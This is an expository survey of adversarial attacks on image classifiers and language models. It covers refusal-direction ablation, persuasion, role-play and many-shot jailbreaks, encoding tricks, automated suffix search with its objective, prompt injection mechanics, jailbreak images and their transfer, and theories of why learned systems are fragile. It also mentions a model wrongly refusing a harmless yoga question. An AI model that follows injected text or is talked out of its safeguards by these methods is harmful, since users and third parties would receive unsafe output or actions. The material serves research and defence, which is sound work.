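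Arditi and colleagues removed a direction associated with refusal from the internal activations of 13 open chat models, which had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but after the removal they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed the models' scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so refusal was largely separable from their other abilities.

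The effect varied more on a tougher benchmark. Removing the direction gave a success rate of 79.2% against Qwen 7B. Against Llama-2 7B, the rate was 22.6% when the model received Meta's standard opening instructions, which include safety guidelines, and 79.9% when it didn't. The guidelines evidently supported refusal through some mechanism that the edit left intact.

Several groups have since revised the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies regions of activation space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to saying that a question is incomplete. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine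 similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the refusals were worded. Removing one direction usually undid fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds undid between 69.5% and 87.1%. Refusal thus seems to have a shared part that a single direction can control and other parts specific to each kind of request.

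A model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pushing activations along a harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a refusal direction made models refuse without changing whether they judged the instructions harmful. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model from refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found a signal of harmfulness deep into harmful responses, and the signal became clearer as the response went on. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing one of these two directions before the model starts to write.

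Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Removing the refusal direction still works on these models, and *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports a 91% success rate on harmful instructions after removing it from Qwen3-14B. The written reasoning also affects whether they comply. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied a small reasoning model that had refused all 100 of their harmful instructions. When they pushed its activations away from refusal, it complied with 39% of the instructions if it kept its original reasoning, 70% if it had no reasoning, and 94% if it wrote new reasoning under the push. With the push removed, the new reasoning alone was enough to make it comply with 48%.

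Reasoning does not always protect a model. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether it would refuse. In several poorly protected reasoning models, the estimated chance of refusal stayed high throughout the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching some of these heads off reduced the attack success rate to below 10%.

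All of these experiments used open models, most with 14 billion weights or fewer. They show that refusal can have a simple, removable structure, but they don't establish whether it does in the largest commercial systems, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. The structure also varies with the training method. In two of Nguyen and colleagues' three models, training on written reasoning spread the refusal signal gradually across the layers, while the other methods concentrated it in the middle layers.

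### Attacks in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks need no technical skill. The attacker gives a reason to comply, claims authority, or sets up a fiction in which a character would answer. In a 2025 experiment with 28,000 conversations, Meincke and colleagues tested whether techniques that persuade people also work on GPT-4o mini. They asked it either for an insult or for help making a regulated drug, with and without techniques such as appeals to authority or to an earlier commitment. The model complied 33% of the time without these techniques and 72% with them. Because an insult does little harm, the average is a better measure of how wording affects compliance than of danger.

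Role-play can work even better, though the results vary widely between models. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a popular role-play prompt from a public website succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. One hypothesis is that such prompts change the character whose words the model is predicting. A base model has learned to write as all kinds of characters, and safety training mostly shapes one of them, the helpful assistant.

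Long contexts give an attacker more text to use in shifting the model's predictions. In many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2024, the prompt can contain hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. The model has learned to continue patterns, so it tends to continue this one, and adding more examples strengthens the attack. Chain-of-thought hijacking instead puts a long stretch of harmless reasoning before the harmful request, which dilutes the refusal signal, according to Yang and colleagues' summary.

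Unusual encodings exploit mismatched generalisation. Besides Base64, attackers have used simple ciphers, rare languages, deliberate misspellings, and words split into pieces. Each works only if the model can still recover the meaning and its safety training does not cover the encoding. Reasoning models can close part of this gap by decoding a request and then considering what it asks for. In an example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, the o1 model decoded a request for untraceable payment methods, recognised the trick, went through the relevant safety policy and refused. This is one selected example, so it does not show how often the method fails.

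### Automated search and optimisation

An attacker can use one language model to write jailbreaks for another. In PAIR, a method Chao and colleagues published in 2023, the attacking model writes a prompt and repeatedly revises it based on the target's responses. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target and often succeeds within about twenty queries. On the benchmark that Arditi and colleagues used, it succeeded on 58.0% of requests with Qwen 7B and 7.5% with Llama-2 7B. Its prompts are in ordinary language, so they look much like those that people write.

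Other attacks treat the prompt as a mathematical problem, as the image attacks do. The best known is Zou and colleagues' search for strings of near-gibberish, called suffixes because they go at the end of a harmful request. The search tries to find the suffix s that minimises

−log p(t | x, s)

where x is the request and t is a short, agreeable opening for the response. The objective does not mention the harmful content itself. It concerns only the first few tokens, and Qi and colleagues point out that this is enough because refusal is shallow. If the response begins with agreement, the model will probably supply the rest.

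The formula resembles the one for image attacks, but the search is much harder. The gradient accurately predicts the effect of a small change, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. In a prompt, the attacker has to replace one whole token with another, and the gradient predicts the effect of that only roughly. Trying every suffix is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size that Llama-2 uses, allows about 10⁹⁰ different suffixes of 20 tokens.

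Zou and colleagues therefore used the gradient to pick out promising replacements, then ran the model to see which ones helped. They repeated this for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 trials for one 20-token suffix. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues' strongest test of their CIFAR-10 network took twenty gradient steps per image. If the target model also accepts images, an attacker can avoid much of this computation by optimising an image's pixels instead.

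On the same benchmark used for PAIR, the suffix attack succeeded on 79.5% of requests with Qwen 7B and 34.5% with Llama-2 7B. Against a closed model, the attack has to rely on suffixes developed on an open one. Zou and colleagues reported that some suffixes transferred, but Arditi and colleagues say it is unclear how much they do.

Arditi and colleagues also examined what a suffix does inside a model. They added a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B to 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. Activations along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless instructions, while a random suffix of the same length left them high. The attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the adversarial suffix added, they attended mainly to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix on one small model,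 and other suffixes may work differently.

### How prompt injection works

A prompt injection often doesn't have to get past refusal at all. It exploits the model's difficulty in telling whose instructions it is reading.

An application gives the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as a single sequence. A chat template adds special markers to show where each part begins and ends. The markers are also tokens, and they affect the output only through weights the model learned in training, as the surrounding words do. Nothing in the network prevents a sentence in the web page from influencing the answer as a sentence from the user would.

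Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, and programmers found a reliable solution. A program can send the command and the data separately, so that the database parses the command before it processes the data, and nothing in the data can become part of the command. An ordinary language model has no such separation. It processes all tokens with the same machinery and has to infer from position, markers, wording and context whether a sentence is a command or material to work on.

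Deciding which instructions to follow is hard even when nobody is attacking. Documents often contain legitimate instructions, such as a recipe's step to heat the oven or a colleague's emailed request for a file by Friday. An assistant asked only to summarize the email should report the request without acting on it, but one asked to deal with the morning's email may be right to send the file. A blanket rule against following instructions in documents would block attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from sending that file.

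An attacker exploits this ambiguity by writing text that seems to have the authority of the user or developer, or that presents an extra action as a normal part of the task. An application can strip out fake copies of the special markers, but removing every sentence that sounds like an instruction is hard.

The consequences depend on what the application lets the model do. An assistant that can only write summaries might produce a misleading one. If the assistant can also search private files and send messages, a single sentence on a web page can start a chain of actions, with each result going back into the same sequence of tokens. People have planted such text on real websites. The user may see nothing unusual, because the attacker's text is on a page that only the assistant read.

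## Why do learned systems have these weaknesses?

Researchers have not agreed on the mechanism, as Gorton and Lewis noted in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), and Salvatore and colleagues wrote much the same in March 2026. The linear explanation, in which many tiny changes add up because they all line up with the weights, accounts for much of the weakness. But it does not easily explain why the many small steps of PGD do so much more damage than a single large one. Other explanations involve the patterns in the training data, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the amount of data, the size of the model, or the range of inputs that a network accepts as members of a class. Several of these explanations could be true of the same network.

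### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use any pattern that helps predict the label, from a pair of ears to a texture too faint for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial perturbations work by changing the patterns people don't notice.

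They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, their definitions come to this:

useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary images but misleads it under attack. For example, if a feature points towards the correct class by 0.1 on average and an attacker can shift it by 0.3, the attacker can make it point away from that class by 0.2 on average.

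To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a picture of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gets 10% on CIFAR-10.

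In one version they chose each wrong label at random. In a harsher version every class always received the same wrong label, so that all dogs became cats. Whatever a network learns from the visible content of that second training set will mislead it on the test, because it will have learned to call dog shapes "cat". These are the accuracies on unaltered test images, for CIFAR-10 and for a selection of ImageNet categories:

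| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations therefore carried real information about the classes. This may also explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the version with fixed wrong labels. Attacks built on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this version.

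In one experiment, researchers altered training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network was fairly robust even though it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data and not from the training method.

Two critics narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information leaks into the version with random labels, which could explain a small part of its accuracy. This objection does not apply to the version with fixed labels, where any leak would lower accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contain no useful features and do not transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features need not be the only cause. A later challenge, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), compares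 the features across different kinds of training and argues against counting a feature as a real part of the data if it is useful mainly to one kind.

Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition, a term from earlier interpretability work for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in another. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they report only that training for robustness changed superposition, so it remains unclear whether reducing superposition would make a real network more robust.

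### Most points lie near a boundary

Another explanation is based on geometry and would apply to any classifier, however it learned. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

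They trained a small network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, finding no errors. Then they searched for errors with a version of PGD that kept every point on its own sphere, so that the altered point still belonged to its class. From a point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

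The explanation is that nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator runs. Even if a classifier's errors all sit together in a cap around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, and so comes near to almost every other point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than about

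Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only raises the limit to about 0.23. On this task, a classifier with any errors worth measuring is bound to have adversarial examples.

The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained one by giving unlimited data to a network whose structure suited the task. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that classifies the same spheres almost perfectly, even under attack, using a modest amount of data.

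Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the geometric argument to images, which they treat as points in a cube with one dimension for each colour value. Take a class to which the classifier assigns half of the cube. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or within a distance ε of an error with a probability of at least

1 − U · T(2.5 ε)

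Here ε is a straight-line distance, and T(z) is the share of a bell curve more than z standard deviations above the mean. U, the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube, measures how tightly the class is packed. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube.

For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the formula gives more than 99%. A distance of 1 is very short in CIFAR-10's 3,072-dimensional cube, whose diagonal is about 55. But real photographs are far from evenly spread. A change within the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value has a straight-line length of at most 1.74, and at that distance the guarantee disappears once U passes about 150,000. A class exceeds that if it uses only half of the range in 18 of its 3,072 colour values (2¹⁸ is about 262,000). Real classes are packed far more tightly than this because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly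 correlated. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge the condition and call the question in their title ill-posed.

Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more dimensions does not in itself make images easier to attack. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a block of identical pixels adds many dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool. Ordinary networks did become more fragile on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to training. CIFAR-10 photographs were much easier to attack than enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions, which suggests that variety within a class matters more than the number of dimensions.

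Real networks also seem to be much more fragile than geometry requires. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews this literature and cites a later result that adversarial examples are not inevitable when each class is sufficiently localised. The theorems show that a classifier can be very accurate and still have errors close to nearly every input, but not that image classifiers must have this weakness.

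### Too little data or too small a model

If robust classifiers are possible, training may still fail to find them because it has too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) formalized this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* with two overlapping clouds of points that have opposite centres in d dimensions. They set the noise so that one labelled example is enough to build a classifier with 99% accuracy.

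Such a classifier uses the example as its weights, and those weights are mostly noise. The noise cancels out on ordinary inputs, but not when an attacker pushes every value in the direction of its noisy weight. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly as ε²√d. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, √d is about 55. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better, with a lower bound that differs from ε²√d only by a logarithmic factor.

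Schmidt and colleagues' results on real images also suggest that resisting attacks requires more training examples. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network learned to classify its training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without one. The requirement depends on the kind of data, though. In a second model that Schmidt and colleagues analysed, every value is close to either black or white, as in scanned digits. Rounding each value removes small perturbations, so a classifier that does this needs no extra examples.

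Size may be another constraint. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(nd / p)

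The proof starts from the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output on most of the data. The chance that one particular function fits n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so for any of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L². This gives the law, that L must be at least about √(nd/p). A model with about as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but only with an L of at least about √d. To fit it smoothly, the model needs about d times as many parameters as examples.

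Bubeck and Sellke applied the formula to ImageNet, guessing that its images have an effective dimension about a hundred times lower than their number of pixel values. They estimated that robustness would require 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, whereas the networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this reasoning highly speculative. The law also assumes that the labels contain noise and that the model fits them more closely than the noise warrants, so developers can avoid its conclusion by stopping training early.

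Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proved that the same bound holds for data with more extreme values than Bubeck and Sellke allowed, as long as the model is not too large for its dataset. For much larger models, the bound weakens and requires only about n√d parameters instead of about nd. In both cases, reaching the minimum size may not be enough to make a model robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed fragile at every size.

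### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and researchers disagree about whether it has to. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a constructed case where it must, even with unlimited data. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. A weak feature is a random number whose average leans very slightly towards the label. A classifier that averages enough weak features is more than 99% accurate, but an attacker who can change each feature only slightly can make all the weak ones lean towards the wrong label.

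The trade-off between accuracy and robustness arises because the classifier cannot distinguish between two situations. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak ones are right. In the other 95%, the attacker can reverse the weak features to produce an input that looks exactly the same, but the strong feature is right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, which is a fifth of the 5%. It therefore follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of such conflicts, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both ordinary and attacked inputs.

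This conclusion depends on how the example was set up. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker's changes do not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. The weak features provide most of the evidence about the class in this artificial example, so reversing them all is more like replacing a cat with a dog than adding faint noise to a picture of a cat.

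In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether real images are like the example. They measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class in four standard datasets, leaving out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images from different classes differed by 0.212 (54 steps out of 255) in at least one colour value, while the usual budget is eight steps. Across the four datasets, the gaps were three to seven times the usual budgets, or more.

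Yang and colleagues proved that with gaps that wide, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Building that classifier requires knowing where each class lies, but a learner has only a finite sample. Their result therefore shows that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict on these datasets, but it doesn't show how to train a network that has both. The robust training methods they tested all did much better on training images than on new ones, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' claim that robustness requires more data.

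### Classes that fill nearly all of image space

The most recent of these explanations concerns inputs that look meaningless to people. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start with random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90%. With a standard network, the results still look like noise to a person.

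They measure how many dimensions such a set fills by a quantity called the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of the set's principal directions. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio falls to 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

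The inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class had a participation ratio, an estimate of their dimension, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The image-and-text model CLIP showed the same gap. Its manifold for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom".

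Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to connect this to adversarial examples. They replace the manifold with an ellipsoid that has d dimensions, inside a cube with D dimensions, and work out the expected squared distance to it from a random point:

distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because the point and the ellipsoid line up in that direction only by chance. When D is 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions and about 50 for one with all of them. So a class that extends in nearly every direction is close to everything, including pictures of other classes. The toy model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size, since a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that a budget of 8/255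 permits.

They then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had some form of adversarial training. Networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds with fewer dimensions that lay farther from random starting points. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. In the network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the classes with the fewest dimensions produced samples that a person could recognise as a horse, a dog or a deer.

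The causal link is established only in the toy model. Across the 18 real networks, the evidence is a correlation. None of their developers set out to reduce the dimension, so adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks are often above 95%. For a robust network, the same threshold therefore picks out inputs that are more unusual. A direct test would be to train networks only for a lower dimension and then attack them.

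### Do adversarial images fool people too?

If perturbations change real features of an image, they might also affect people slightly. "Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" (2018) reported that volunteers who saw each picture for a small fraction of a second chose the wrong category more often when the picture had a perturbation designed to transfer between networks.

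*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, describes experiments without that emphasis on speed. For two methods of generating adversarial images, people agreed with the machine's label well above chance. Agreement above chance is a low standard, because someone may see why a machine would call a pattern a "baseball" rather than a "violin" without taking it for a baseball. The experiments are evidence against the idea that the labels are arbitrary, but they do not show that people and networks share the same weakness.

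The same study examines whether features that people cannot make out are real aspects of the world. These features predict the labels of new photographs, so they are not accidents of one training set. People may miss them only because human eyesight is poor at fine patterns spread across a whole image. If so, a network that uses them is doing what it was trained to do, and the failure lies in a training objective that does not take human perception into account.

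### Why unlikely behaviour can be prompted back

Researchers developed all of these explanations for classifiers, mostly of images. For language models, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves within a theoretical framework that any behaviour training has made rare but not impossible can be brought out by some prompt, and that the probability of success rises with the length of the prompt.

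An example with invented numbers shows why longer prompts help attackers. A model can be thought of as a mixture of two characters, a helpful one with 99.9% of the weight and a malicious one with 0.1%. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which character is speaking. If every sentence is twice as likely to come from the malicious character, ten sentences multiply its odds by 1,024 and raise its share from 0.1% to about 51%. If better training had made its initial share a thousand times smaller, one in a million, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences to reach the same share.

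The argument holds only if the unwanted behaviour keeps some probability. This is almost always true, because a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero. The example depends mostly on two further assumptions. The malicious character must remain distinct enough for each sentence to count as evidence, and the model must keep shifting towards that character as the evidence builds up. Training could weaken the second assumption, for instance by teaching a model to treat a long run of such sentences as a sign of an attack. The theorem also gives no method for finding the prompt, which may be too long for the model to read, and it does not cover a separate filter that checks the output.

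Wolf and colleagues cite jailbreaks of early ChatGPT, which got the model to play a malicious persona, as a demonstration. Many-shot jailbreaking is perhaps a closer match, since it works better with more examples of compliance.

### Which explanations extend to text

The argument about features applies most easily to language models. A model that refuses requests because they contain alarming words is relying on a pattern that predicts harm in the training data, but an attacker can remove those words without changing the request. Nguyen and colleagues' models, which refused harmless questions about killing computer processes, seem to have learned such a pattern. But this is an analogy, and repeating the experiment on mislabelled images with text would be a better test.

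Schmidt and colleagues' theorem is about small numerical changes, so it does not apply directly to prompts. Its general point is that good average behaviour takes much less data than good worst-case behaviour. This resembles the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model's capabilities do.

The concentration theorems apply poorly to text. They assume a space where distance is meaningful and inputs can change by any small amount. A prompt is a sequence of separate tokens, and whoever writes it has no original prompt to stay close to. Shafahi and colleagues prove a version for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, which is more like replacing a few words, but it still assumes that images are spread through a cube.

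Salvatore and colleagues suggest that their account might extend to language models. For any next token, they expect there to be exponentially many strings of gibberish that make a model predict it with high probability. The near-gibberish suffixes that Zou and colleagues found are consistent with this, but nobody has yet measured the dimension of such a set of strings, as Salvatore and colleagues did for images. The account explains less about jailbreaks in plain language, where the model interprets the prompt much as a person would and complies anyway.

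## Are the image attacks and the prompt attacks the same failure?

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) aims to unite research on adversarial examples with research on the alignment of language models. The case for treating image and prompt attacks as the same failure starts from training. A classifier learns from ordinary photographs and an aligned model from ordinary conversations, so each behaves well on similar inputs. An attacker searches for unusual inputs on which either model behaves badly.

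Early evidence from text seemed to point the other way. Carlini and colleagues took two existing programs that search for adversarial text and let them alter up to 30 tokens to make a model produce a given toxic phrase. The better program succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such output. The low success rate meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the programs were poor at finding attacks.

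To find out whether the attack programs had failed against Vicuna because the model was safe or because the programs searched poorly, Carlini and colleagues tested them on GPT-2 puzzles. They had already solved these puzzles by brute force, so they knew each one had a solution. The better program solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a stronger search would break aligned models, and Zou and colleagues published their suffix attack the following month.

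Jailbreaks also transfer between models, as adversarial images do between classifiers. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 known strategies to 313 harmful requests and gave the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then computed

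similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model)

Among highly similar pairs of models, a prompt's strength against one model was always a good predictor of its success against the other. Some dissimilar pairs showed the same pattern, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. When the researchers trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better against the original. Papernot and colleagues' substitute classifiers worked in much the same way.

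The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* presents the history of image robustness as a "cautionary tale" for alignment researchers. A model that refuses a harmful question may look aligned, but there are countless other ways to ask the same thing.

### Where the two problems differ

Rando and colleagues accept that history but argue that language models pose a harder and less clearly defined problem. Without a limit like epsilon, it is unclear what should count as an attack. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage will get harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain an open model or delete some of its weights, because an attacker who wants only harmful information does not need the model to work well otherwise. The same freedom would make attacks on image classifiers trivial, since anyone can retrain a classifier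 to give wrong answers.

Using a language model to judge harm creates a further problem. A developer could build the evaluator's judge into a defence and block every answer the judge considers harmful. The defence would get a perfect score but still let through any harmful answer the judge misses.

The main differences are as follows:

| | Image attack on a classifier | Jailbreak of a language model |
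|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Images within ε of an original | Any text the model can read |
| Correct behaviour | Depends on what the image shows | Withholding harmful content, however the user asks |
| Evidence of success | A wrong label | A harmful answer, in the opinion of a judge |
| Goal of an automated search | A higher loss on the correct label | Often a substitute, such as an agreeable opening |
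| Method of search | Gradient steps on colour values | Replacing tokens, or rewriting by people or other models |

Prompt injections fall in between. The attacker can write anything, but an evaluator can often check directly whether the attack worked, for instance by seeing whether the assistant sent an email.

Some of these differences reflect researchers' choices. Epsilon is only a convention, and researchers could also bound the jailbreak problem, for example by limiting the attacker to a fixed-length prefix. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent, because a language model can refuse in every context to explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own, so a developer cannot easily specify what the model should never say.

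Rando and colleagues also pointed out that people were better than automated methods at finding jailbreaks, while programs had long outperformed people at attacking image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people consistently did better than automated methods in evaluations of leading models. People no longer have this advantage in prompt injection. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. On scenarios from a competition held in late 2025, the model found more successful injections than the human contestants had. Even GPT-5.5, without that training, roughly matched the contestants when it had to produce a single attack.

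Much of the human advantage therefore came from the weakness of the automated methods of the time. But GPT-Red writes an attack and revises it based on the target's response. It does not follow a gradient through the input as PGD does, so researchers in the two fields still search for attacks in different ways.

### Images that jailbreak language models

Both kinds of attack apply to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. In a common design, a small network called a projector converts the image encoder's output into the form the language model uses for tokens. An attacker who has the weights can therefore make a harmful answer more probable by adjusting the picture gradually instead of swapping whole words.

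Carlini and colleagues used PGD on images to make four open vision-language models produce toxic text in every attempt. Their text-search programs had mostly failed against Vicuna, the language model inside some of these systems. Small models have remained vulnerable. Zimmerman (2026), in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*, reports that altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests that included the open model BLIP-2.

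Image attacks do not always work better than text attacks. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, which converts pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Gradients cannot pass through this conversion, so they bypassed it with a small network that approximates the conversion. With that network in place, images succeeded on 71% of harmful requests, compared with 64% for text found by Zou and colleagues' method, and took a little over a third of the computation. On the unmodified model, the images' success rate fell to 47.5%, below that of the text attack.

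### Why these images seldom transfer

Adversarial images and text jailbreaks can both transfer between models, so jailbreak images might too. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using more than 40 open models, 18 of which they had built. They optimised each image to make answers that were both harmful and useful more probable across a set of requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score the results.

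Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. None worked on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then optimised images on eight models at once, a standard way to improve transfer between classifiers. These images jailbroke all eight models but failed on every model outside the group.

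The image attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models that started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. An image built on one model raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was built for. Further training of the same model also weakened the attack. An image built on a model after one pass through the training data scored about 40% on that model after three passes, when an ordinary image scored about 30%. Strong transfer required optimising the image on eight close relatives of the target, which an outsider attacking a commercial system would not normally have.

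They suggest that an image may give the search too much freedom. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has about a hundred digits, but the number of possible 512-by-512 images has nearly two million. With so many options, a search can find an image that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, and nothing in the search favors an image that works more widely. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which supports this explanation.

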